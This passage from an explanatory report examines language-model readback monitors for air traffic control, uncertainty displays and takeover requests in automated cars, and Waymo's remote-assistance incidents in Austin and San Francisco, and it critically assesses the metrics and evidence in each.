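4. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model that the researchers left unmodified, receives the exchange, the classifier's label and the examples. It works out the purpose and the details, or slots, of both messages, compares them and gives a final label.
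5. The same model writes an explanation that names the faulty slot.
6. If the readback is faulty, a fixed rule produces a corrected one by copying the controller's instruction and moving the callsign to the end.

In one test case, a controller told flight CCA 118 to turn right to heading 330. The pilot read back "turn right 30" with the callsign CCA 1118. The classifier labelled this correct, probably because the two messages were similar overall. The language model labelled it incorrect and identified both errors. The rule would then restore heading 330 and CCA 118.

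The rule only copies from the transcript of the controller's instruction, so it can't introduce a new altitude, as a language model writing freely might. But if speech recognition gets the controller's words wrong, the "correction" repeats the mistake.

### How well SCOPE performed

Deng and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic. Real faulty readbacks are hard to collect, so they altered real correct ones, for instance by changing a value or removing a required detail. The altered readbacks made up 44% of the test set, so the results don't show how many alerts would be false in ordinary traffic.

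SCOPE labeled 91.05% of exchanges correctly, compared with 87.02% for the classifier alone. Most of the gain came from incorrect readbacks, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. Without the classifier's labels, the language model's accuracy fell to 74%. SCOPE still mislabeled about 24 of the 268 incorrect readbacks, although a label such as "incomplete" would also have produced an alert.

SCOPE's reported correction rate is 96.63%, or 488 of 505 faulty readbacks. It isn't clear which readbacks were counted. The total includes 284 incorrect readbacks, of which SCOPE corrected 269, but the test set contains only 268 incorrect readbacks. The count may cover readbacks that SCOPE flagged as faulty, which would leave out the faults it missed. Either way, the rate mostly measures detection, because copying the instruction is easy once SCOPE has found a fault.

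Two other language models, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and no controller rated them. The models' average scores were, respectively, 4.66 and 4.81 for accuracy, 4.24 and 3.87 for completeness, and 4.13 and 4.20 for conciseness. The models saw SCOPE's label but not the true one, so a convincing explanation of a wrong label could have scored well. The scores also don't measure whether a controller with a dozen aircraft on the frequency could use the explanation in time.

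Another result counted as a success in the test but could be a false alarm in service. The instruction was for CHH 7566, and the transcript of the readback ended in "CHH 75". SCOPE labelled the readback incorrect, which matched the answer key. However, Deng and colleagues suspect that the speech-processing software cut the number short, in which case the pilot may have said it correctly.

With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, SCOPE took an average of 3.17 seconds per exchange, and its accuracy fell to 88.07%. Deng and colleagues compare this time with an average delay of 4.7 seconds before an aircraft responds to an instruction. If both times are measured from the end of the readback, the controller has about 1.5 seconds, minus any time for speech recognition, to read the alert and radio a correction before the aircraft responds. A later alert could still be useful, since an aircraft may need minutes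 to reach a wrong altitude, but the aircraft would already have started the wrong maneuver.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

SCOPE's accuracy figure gives a wrong radio frequency and a wrong altitude the same weight. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (August 2026), Chang, Pham and colleagues asked 40 controllers how serious different errors are. Thirty worked in China, five in Singapore and five in India.

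The controllers rated how serious each type of error was on a scale from 0 to 10. Errors in callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8, followed by headings at 7.2, conditions at 5.1, frequencies at 3.9 and speeds at 2.6. A condition is a phrase such as "after passing ALPHA" that limits when the pilot may act. The researchers turned these ratings into weights of 1 for callsigns, altitudes and runways, 0.8 for headings, 0.5 for conditions, and 0.4 for frequencies and speeds.

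The controllers disagreed considerably about the risk of a readback with a missing condition, which the weight for conditions does not show. Half classified the risk as "high", while 45% chose one of the two more severe levels, "critical" or "extreme". The risk probably depends on the condition, since one may prevent a collision while another only improves traffic flow.

In the first of two tests, eight language models extracted the actions and slots from 500 real utterances from the United States and Europe. Five controllers had annotated the right answers. For each action, the researchers calculated a linear score and a geometric one:

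AR-Lin = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

AR-Geo = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of slot i, and mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered that slot and 0 otherwise. The constant ε, set to 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, both scores are zero.

In the instruction "BAW123, climb flight level 250 after ALPHA", the callsign has a weight of 1, the altitude 1 and the condition 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

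| Missing slot | AR-Lin | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Altitude | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60 | ε^(1/2.5) = 0.01 |
| Condition | 2 / 2.5 = 0.80 | ε^(0.5/2.5) = 0.10 |

An instruction to climb is useless without an altitude, but AR-Lin still scores it at 60% because the callsign and condition are right. Under AR-Geo, correct slots don't make up for a missing one in this way.

The exact value of AR-Geo depends partly on ε. If ε were 0.001, the two faulty versions would score 0.06 and 0.25. Chang and colleagues report that changing ε by four orders of magnitude left both scores and rankings unchanged. Unchanged rankings are plausible, but unchanged scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. AR-Geo is therefore better suited to comparing models than to measuring how often a model is safe.

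### What the eight models missed

The table shows results for prompts without worked examples. F1, the conventional score, weights every slot equally. The last column is the share of utterances for which the model recovered every action and every required slot.

| Model | F1 | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 36% |
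| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 8% |

Most of the difference between F1 and AR-Geo comes from the geometric formula, although Chang and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between semantic accuracy and safety. AR-Lin also uses the controllers' weights, and it is at least as high as F1 for most of the models. The column for complete answers is easier to interpret, and it shows that even GPT-5.4 got everything right in fewer than half of the utterances.

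Some of these failures were only differences in how the models divided up the text, which would hardly matter to a controller. A slot counts as recovered only if the model marks exactly the right words. Four of the models found an average of 21% of headings under this rule. But in the 93 utterances with a numerical heading, the same four kept the number 74% to 94% of the time, often by marking "turn left heading two eight zero" as one piece instead of two.

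Missing conditions are a more serious problem. About half of the actions that scored below 0.10 on AR-Geo lacked a condition, and a single missing slot accounted for 61% of the scores below that threshold. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who follows the first may climb into traffic that the second was meant to avoid.

Prompts with rules and examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.49 to 0.71 on AR-Geo. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised Qwen3-8B from 0.11 to 0.52 with the usual training loss, and to 0.69 with a loss that gave dangerous errors more weight. The weighting may not explain all of the difference between 0.52 and 0.69, because the weighted version also trained for three passes through the data instead of two.

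Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs on how well it preserved the meaning of the instruction, as a test of whether AR-Geo matches expert judgement. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with AR-Geo, 0.59 with AR-Lin and 0.44 with F1. AR-Geo's correlation was the highest, but it accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings.

Controllers also judged which of two outputs was safer, in pairs where the one with the higher F1 had lost something critical. AR-Geo agreed with their choices 76% of the time, AR-Lin 64% and F1 41%. F1 was bound to do badly given how the researchers built the pairs, but 41% is surprisingly high. It implies that controllers preferred the output with the critical loss in about two pairs out of five.

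### Judging how dangerous a readback is

The second test is closer to a monitor's job. Models compared an instruction with a readback, decided whether the readback was correct, and rated its risk as correct, high, critical or extreme. The test used 1,000 constructed readbacks, 100 for each of ten types. Three types were correct, including some readbacks with harmless fillers such as "uh" or with numbers in a different format. The other seven had faults, such as a wrong altitude, a missing condition or the callsign "BAW132" instead of "BAW123".

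The Dangerous Downgrade Rate is the share of all readbacks that a model rates as less risky than they are:

DDR = (number of readbacks with predicted risk below true risk) / N

A monitor that rates risks too low might show a quiet notice where it should sound an alarm, or show nothing.

| Model | Right on whether the readback was correct | Right risk level | DDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
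| GPT-4o mini, rules and examples | 80.2% | 54.0% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4% | 64.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rules and examples | 89.6% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 38.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 93.0% | 90.6% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.6% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o mini underrated the risk of 459 readbacks. Only the 700 faulty readbacks can be underrated, so its rate is about 66%, higher than it first appears. Most downgrades were by a single level, but even that matters for a high-risk fault, because the next level down is "correct" and the controller would get no alert.

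A low DDR does not by itself make a good monitor. A program that rated every readback as extreme would have a DDR of zero, and it would judge correctness accurately 70% of the time because 70% of the readbacks were faulty. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than such a program. After fine-tuning, its DDR rose from 3.1% to 8.0%, probably because it stopped giving overly extreme ratings, while its other results improved greatly.

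The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on the same ten types of constructed error. Real pilots mumble, correct themselves mid-sentence and make mistakes that fit none of the ten types. Chang and colleagues say their results don't show that the models are ready for use.

### When speech recognition supplies the text

All of these scores come from transcripts, but a working monitor would have to start from noisy radio audio. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, May 2026) measured the difference on 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi airport. Its Risk Score is linear, with weights from five tower controllers in Beijing, and higher is better.

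GPT-4o mini scored 0.45 on clean transcripts. It scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on text from four versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and 0.01 on text from another recogniser, wav2vec2. The share of transmissions with the right action and all critical slots fell from 16% to zero. With Whisper, the model still recognised the type of action almost as well as on clean transcripts, but it lost the callsigns, taxiways and other details.

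Performance would probably drop less with a specialised system than it did in the study, which used general-purpose, open-source recognisers. Some of the drop may also come from formatting, because Whisper often writes "120" where a transcriber might write "one two zero".

In Iceland, HAAWAII's speech recogniser, built for air traffic, got about 3% of controllers' words and 10% of pilots' words wrong. HAAWAII's rules extracted the full command from 88% of pilots' transmissions when given perfect transcripts, but from only 71% when given the recogniser's output. For controllers, the recogniser's errors lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. Pilots' speech is harder because they abbreviate more and their audio is worse, but it is where a readback monitor has to find the mistake.

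*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (November 2026) describes a newer design that skips the separate transcript. Its model takes in audio and outputs the words with the speaker's role, callsign, commands and values. The paper demonstrates readback checking only on individual examples, including one real error that the model caught, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with HAAWAII's.

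### Whether alerts help controllers catch errors

Controllers have annotated utterances, weighted errors, rated model outputs and recorded difficult readbacks for this research. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that in an evaluation involving five controllers, HAAWAII's monitor detected over 66% of errors with a false alarm rate below 50%. These figures describe the software's performance, but no published trial seems to have measured whether controllers caught more wrong readbacks with alerts than without them.

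The technology has come close to a test with people under live conditions. On 29 June 2022, the HAAWAII team connected its prototype to live voice and surveillance data in the Reykjavik operations room. In April 2023, DLR still listed user feedback as a need, and it had not decided what kind of feedback the system should give or when an error was worth the controller's attention. One option was to show the output to a supervisor instead. Deng and colleagues also leave such tests to future work.

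DLR's slides compare the monitor's detection rate of 82% with 40–60% for humans. That comparison is too favourable to the monitor for en-route traffic, where the older studies found that controllers caught 90% of errors unaided. The monitor is also useful only if it catches errors the controller misses, so it matters little which of the two detects more alone. If tower controllers miss 370 of 1,000 readback errors, a monitor with 80% sensitivity would flag 296 of those, provided its misses were independent of theirs. It would flag far fewer if the same static and clipped words caused both to miss errors. Controllers might also listen less carefully once they had a monitor. A simulator trial that counted hearback errors with the alerts on and off would show the combined effect.

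*ATCion* (2026), a user study from September, tested visual aids that show instructions in the cockpit. For messages with more than four terms, average readback accuracy was 48.9% with audio, 77.5% with text and 78.6% with icons. The differences were much smaller for shorter messages, at 85.4%, 85.6% and 89.6%. The estimates for long messages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 32% to 66% for audio and 68% to 88% for icons. Still, the results suggest that showing pilots long instructions could prevent many of the errors that a monitor would otherwise have to catch.

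## Uncertainty displays for drivers of automated cars

An air traffic controller is already listening to the radio when a readback alert appears, but the driver of an automated car may be watching a film. What the driver has to do depends on the level of automation. In a partly automated car, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the driver can do something else but must take over when the car requests it. (Robotaxis have no driver to ask, so some send their questions to remote staff.)

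A takeover request is a fallback prompt with a deadline. It is usually a sound and a message, given a few seconds before the system reaches its limit. In many experiments, drivers have seven seconds to take over. Mercedes-Benz allows ten on real roads, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

An uncertainty display continuously shows how well the car is handling current conditions, for example as a row of bars, so that drivers can look up before any takeover request comes. It is in effect a confidence score for the car's whole interpretation of the road. Unlike a request, it doesn't require a response, so a driver who is busy with something else can ignore it.

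### The first simulator experiments

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group had a display of seven bars behind the steering wheel that indicated how well the car could cope, and the control group did not. According to the summary by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency* (2019), drivers with the bars spent more time on other tasks and looked away from the road for longer, but still took back control faster than the control group.

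They also trusted the car less on average. Helldin and colleagues interpreted this as better calibrated trust. This is possible, but a lower average isn't enough to show it, because calibrated trust would fall when the car performed poorly and stay high when it performed well.

Another experiment from the same year found the opposite effect on trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of an uncertain-looking face that appeared in unclear situations. One group had the symbol and the other did not, and both groups drove with a more reliable system and a less reliable one. Drivers with the symbol rated the car as more trustworthy, even though they knew more about the system's fallibility. They also had better situation awareness and, when the automation failed, a longer time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles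 would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

The two displays may have affected trust differently because the bars constantly reminded people that the car could fail, while the face appeared only when something was unclear. The face's absence could have reassured people the rest of the time, as the absence of a hedge may have done in the puzzle experiment.

### A heartbeat in the fog

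Kunze and colleagues used a heartbeat instead of a face because a heartbeat can show several levels of uncertainty. An animated pulse in the instrument cluster sped up from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, with the rate shown as a number next to it. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Fog is a realistic cause of uncertainty because its droplets scatter the laser pulses that lidar sensors use to measure distance.

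Thirty-four people sat in a mock-up of a Land Rover for a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 mph while they searched for targets on a tablet. A control group drove without the heartbeat. Late in the drive, fog cut visibility to about 90 metres. Forty seconds later, the car requested a takeover, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, with another car passing on the right. At 70 mph, the stopped vehicle was then about 220 metres away, so a driver who looked up immediately would probably not have seen it.

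| Average per group | Heartbeat | No display |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. Since the heartbeat group reacted only slightly faster, if at all, its safer takeovers probably came from what its drivers did before the request. During the 40 seconds of thick fog, the share of time these drivers spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share on the tablet fell by as much. The control group's gaze hardly changed in the same fog. Only the heartbeat group's trust ratings rose and fell with visibility.

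Drivers could therefore have learned everything the heartbeat showed by looking through the windscreen. It helped because it got them to look, so we can't infer that a display would help when the car's problem is invisible from the driver's seat, such as a misaligned sensor.

However, the heartbeat group reported significantly more effort than the control group, and completed fewer search tasks even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it, so the benefit might well fade after a few weeks of uneventful driving.

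### Moving the signal out of the instrument cluster

Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), develops a display that uses a strip of light and a vibrating seat, which drivers can notice without looking straight at it. In a simulator, it reduced monitoring glances and perceived effort compared with the heartbeat display, while the benefits for driving and trust remained.

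The thesis also examined function-specific uncertainty, with separate signals for parts of the driving task such as steering and speed. In principle this is more useful than one overall level, because a driver who knows that the system is uncertain about steering can check the lane markings first. But Kunze found that the extra detail raised concerns about workload.

To reduce the workload, the same group designed an augmented-reality display that draws the signals onto the view of the road. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (2018), 46 people ranked three levels of each of 11 visual cues, and hue gave the most consistent order overall. The participants did not drive, and they were told to sort the pictures by urgency because people in pilot studies had struggled to understand system uncertainty and reliability. Drivers could have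 the same difficulty with any of these displays. A car can be very uncertain about something harmless, and a driver who reads uncertainty as urgency will find the display alarmist.

### Sound, vibration and interruptions

Sound and vibration can reach a driver who is looking at a phone. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared visual, auditory and vibrating confidence signals with a baseline, using 34 participants in a virtual-reality simulator. Sound and vibration improved trust, perceived safety and the user experience. In critical situations, participants also spent less time on their other task when they had confidence information.

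Less time on the other task is a promising sign, but the improvements in trust and safety were subjective ratings, which don't establish that a car is safer when it hums at the right moments.

Vibration can also convey more than a general level of uncertainty. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019) tested a belt with 16 small motors on people who were driving manually. When another vehicle was less than nine seconds from a collision, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, and more strongly as the collision got closer. If the system couldn't tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the directions of both lanes. Drivers performed better with this ambiguous signal than with a more cautious version that gave no signal below a set confidence level. The sweep gives the driver two possible answers to check, much as the precise description did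 in the puzzle experiment, whereas a heartbeat of 140 leaves the driver to work out what is wrong.

The largest of these experiments suggests that a visual display alone may not help a driver who is watching something more interesting. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) showed 215 people a filmed 14-minute drive through a city, along a highway and into the suburbs. Short documentaries played on a simulated head-up display, which places images in the driver's view of the road. Participants knew they would have to answer questions about the documentaries afterwards, and also had to press a button whenever they noticed certain road signs.

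The control group had only the documentaries. For a second group, wing-shaped bars beside the picture grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

| | Video only | Bars | Interruptions | Both |
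|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the video area | 473 s | 512 s | 376 s | 355 s |
| The same, excluding periods of high uncertainty | 430 s | 465 s | 352 s | 332 s |
| Median usability score (0–100) | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

People with the bars looked at the video area for 39 seconds longer than the control group, a difference that could be chance. The interruptions clearly reduced the time people spent looking at it, partly because there was no picture to watch during an interruption. The second row covers only periods when the video was playing for everyone, and the two interruption groups still looked at the video area for 78 and 98 seconds less than the control group. They seem to have got into the habit of checking the road.

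Gerber and colleagues also argue that the bars made the interruptions work better by announcing them. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in viewing time between the two interruption groups was far from significant and they relied mainly on visual inspection of animated gaze maps. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many of the road signs they noticed, so it is unclear whether the extra glances improved anyone's awareness of the road. The study didn't measure how well people took over driving.

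Despite the interruptions, usability scores were practically the same in all four groups, and recall of the documentaries didn't differ significantly. Drivers might object more if the car interrupted a film they had chosen themselves, or interrupted them every day on the way to work.

These results are hard to reconcile with the heartbeat study, in which a visual display changed where people looked. The tasks participants did during the drive may explain some of the difference, since the heartbeat study's search for shapes on a tablet is easier to abandon than a documentary. The heartbeat also followed slowly changing fog, while the bars rose and fell constantly in city traffic, and people may have stopped paying attention to them.

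### How early the request should come

If drivers don't respond to a continuous display, a lot depends on the takeover request. Researchers have recently tried to adapt its timing and position to the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulator studies. In one, 29 people received warnings seven seconds before a collision, either head-up or on a tablet beside the steering wheel.

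The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by their gaze patterns. The 15 who spent less time looking at the road missed 14 requests, 12 of which had appeared on the tablet. The other 14 participants missed four. Warnings below the windscreen therefore work worst for drivers who look at the road less, who are also the drivers who most need them.

Surprisingly, Gomaa and colleagues still suggest warnings in that position, with shorter notice, for hazardous events in simple surroundings. Neither of their studies tested short notice of a hazard. The study with hazards always gave seven seconds' notice, and the other, with 37 people, compared 4, 8 and 12 seconds but included no hazardous events.

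The time people need varies enormously. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite an analysis with takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In their own experiment, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always with seven seconds' notice. The researchers subtracted each takeover time from the seven seconds and called the remainder the takeover buffer:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

Safety and comfort were best when drivers had a buffer of five to six seconds left after reacting. The time budget never changed, so these were the drivers who had reacted quickly, within one or two seconds. The experiment therefore can't show that slow drivers would take over more safely if they had more time, although this is plausible, and drivers generally said they wanted more than seven seconds.

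Liang, Calvert and van Lint used these preferences to derive a rule for an adaptive request. The car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Oddly, a driver predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets less total time (8.40 seconds) than one predicted to take 2.9 seconds (9.25 seconds).

The rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% lower. A fixed eight or nine seconds would have been a harder test, because most drivers wanted more than seven. No driver has yet tried the adaptive version. It would also require the car to detect problems early, since at 100 km/h it travels 250 metres in nine seconds.

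In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) used machine-learning models to find which factors predicted a good takeover. They analysed 466 takeovers, apparently from the same experiment. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task. This helps explain why uncertainty displays have mixed effects, since a display that improves awareness but takes a lot of effort to monitor could lead to quick but clumsy takeovers.

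### Confidence cues for pedestrians

Pedestrians also have to decide whether to rely on an automated car, and they have even less time to interpret a display. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In two conditions, a screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car's braking indicated its confidence. It slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, more abruptly when confidence was low.

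People rated the text as clearer than the movement, and they felt safer and trusted the car more when it used text. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the car with the text braked smoothly, while the car that used movement sped up towards a pedestrian in the dark. That is frightening whatever the movement is meant to express, and some participants took it for a system error.

The percentage also confused people. Nobody had explained it to them, and four of the 26 thought it was the battery level. Among those who understood it, one would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another said that even 95% felt insecure. The car also projected a green zebra crossing onto the road in every condition, so at 20% people saw a signal to cross alongside a number that gave them reason to doubt it.

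The car always stopped, even after displaying low confidence, so anyone who waited at 20% did so needlessly. The study also had no condition without a confidence cue. Its results therefore show how people felt about the cues, but not whether such cues would prevent accidents.

### Scripted uncertainty and real detectors

A more basic limitation is that in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the car would be uncertain. The heartbeat followed the density of the simulated fog. The belt lost track of a vehicle's lane at distances over 33 metres in rain or tunnels, and the researchers invented the pedestrian percentages. For the city drive, 18 experts watched the film and used a mouse wheel to rate how difficult each moment was, some from the point of view of the car's sensors and others from that of a human driver. The researchers used the average of these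 ratings as the car's uncertainty.

This is a reasonable way to test a display, since everyone gets the same signal at the same time. But the signal was a good one by design. In the heartbeat study, uncertainty was at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the only failure. A real car would often drive through fog without failing. Suppose a driver goes through 100 foggy stretches in a year and two of them end in a takeover request. The display would reach its maximum 98 times without a takeover request following, and the driver might learn to ignore it.

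The opposite error, unwarranted confidence, is more dangerous. In the simulator, the car recognised the stopped vehicle and requested a takeover. A real perception system may misclassify a stopped lorry as background with high confidence. The heart on the display would then beat calmly, and the driver would get no takeover request. A driver who had learned to look up only when the display changed could be worse off than one with no display. A separate detector for unusual scenes might catch some of these cases.

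Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) appear to have run the published test closest to a live system, in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They recorded a real drive with a prototype car and drew onto the view of the road both the car's planned path and the paths that a real algorithm predicted for other vehicles. An earlier online study with 280 people and a simulated drive found that colour was the best way to show that a prediction was uncertain.

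The 238 people who watched a recording of the real drive online trusted the car more when they could see its planned path, and felt safer when they could see the predictions for other vehicles. As in the 2023 comparison of sound and vibration, these results are ratings, and the viewers couldn't take over. Researchers could go further by selecting recordings in which the algorithm made a serious mistake, showing them in a simulator with the uncertainty the algorithm computed at the time, and counting how often drivers intervened with and without the display. They would have to include plenty of uneventful driving so that participants also experienced false alarms.

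## Robotaxis that put questions to remote staff

When a robotaxi meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to an employee in an operations centre, possibly in another state or country. This is a fallback prompt, although the car may keep moving while it waits for the answer.

The industry calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, the remote assistant provides information or advice, and the automated system alone determines how to act on it safely.

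### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a typical example. A car reaches a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and sends a remote worker, called an agent, a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Depending on the request, the agent answers a question, tells the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path. The car keeps control throughout and uses the reply as one more piece of information.

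Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describes the process in more detail. Cars send requests in ambiguous situations even if they could confidently proceed, so low confidence isn't the only trigger. Software assigns each request to a free agent with the right certification, who typically spends seconds on it and then returns to the pool. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before an agent answers.

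Remote agents don't monitor the cars between requests, so an agent hasn't seen what led up to a request and has to build situation awareness from scratch. Rewinding the video helps but takes time.

The car can also check some answers much more easily than others. If an agent proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as it did in one of Waymo's videos. An answer about what the cones mean is harder to check, because the car sends that question when its own interpretation of the scene is uncertain.

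### A one-word answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes each way and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
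2. An empty Waymo car, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. Once stopped, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

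The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who saw a school bus but no flashing lights would have given the same answer as one who saw an ordinary lorry. The quoted wording also left out the stop arms, what the car had already detected and what it would do after a "No".

The agent may have had some of this on screen. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long they looked or why they answered as they did. The video might have caught the lights between flashes, or the agent might have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus had finished loading, but both explanations are guesses.

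A more specific prompt, such as "Two stop arms appear to be out. Is that correct?", might help an agent, just as the precise descriptions helped people in the puzzle experiment. It would at least make clear what the agent meant by "No".

### How the answer could outweigh the car's own evidence

The order of events strongly suggests that the answer led the car to drive on, but the NTSB has not explained how the software weighed the answer or whether the car would have moved without it. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped buses in Austin more than 20 times that school year, but it is unclear how many of those times involved an agent.

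An invented example shows how a single answer can outweigh a well-founded suspicion. Suppose the car estimates a 70% probability that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

P(loading | "No") = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

The car would now be about 95% sure that it could go, but if it went every time, it would pass a loading bus in about one of every 22 such cases. Waiting takes a few seconds and a mistake could kill a child, so the car should move only when the probability that the bus is loading is far lower. A second "No" from an independent agent would reduce that probability to about 0.1%. The second answer would add much less if both agents were looking at the same misleading video, because their answers would not be independent.

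Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestions and refuse unsafe paths. In Austin, the lane ahead was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to refuse. The danger was that a child might step out, which is why the law requires drivers to stop even when the road is empty. (Some robot planners come with mathematical guarantees, but these too can assume that the person answers correctly.)

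### What investigators have found since

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline about human error goes further than the investigation has. The NTSB has also added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370. When the investigation opened in January, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the final report would take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

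A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining the car's software. Waymo told NHTSA that it finished a software fix for the school bus problem on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether that fix was adequate, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is not a finding of a defect, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

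### Too many questions in San Francisco

In Austin, a remote agent answered promptly but wrongly. Three weeks earlier in San Francisco, so many cars had sent requests for help at once that agents couldn't keep up.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they have chosen the safest action. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in these confirmation checks created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

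At a city hearing in March, a Waymo representative said the cars had coped with the early stages of the outage without many problems. As it continued into the evening, more cars requested checks, which overloaded the system, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The 7,000 crossings and the backlog are compatible, because a queue depends on how quickly requests arrive as well as on how many there are. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests. As a hypothetical example, if staff cleared 20 requests a minute and received 50, the queue would grow by 30 a minute.

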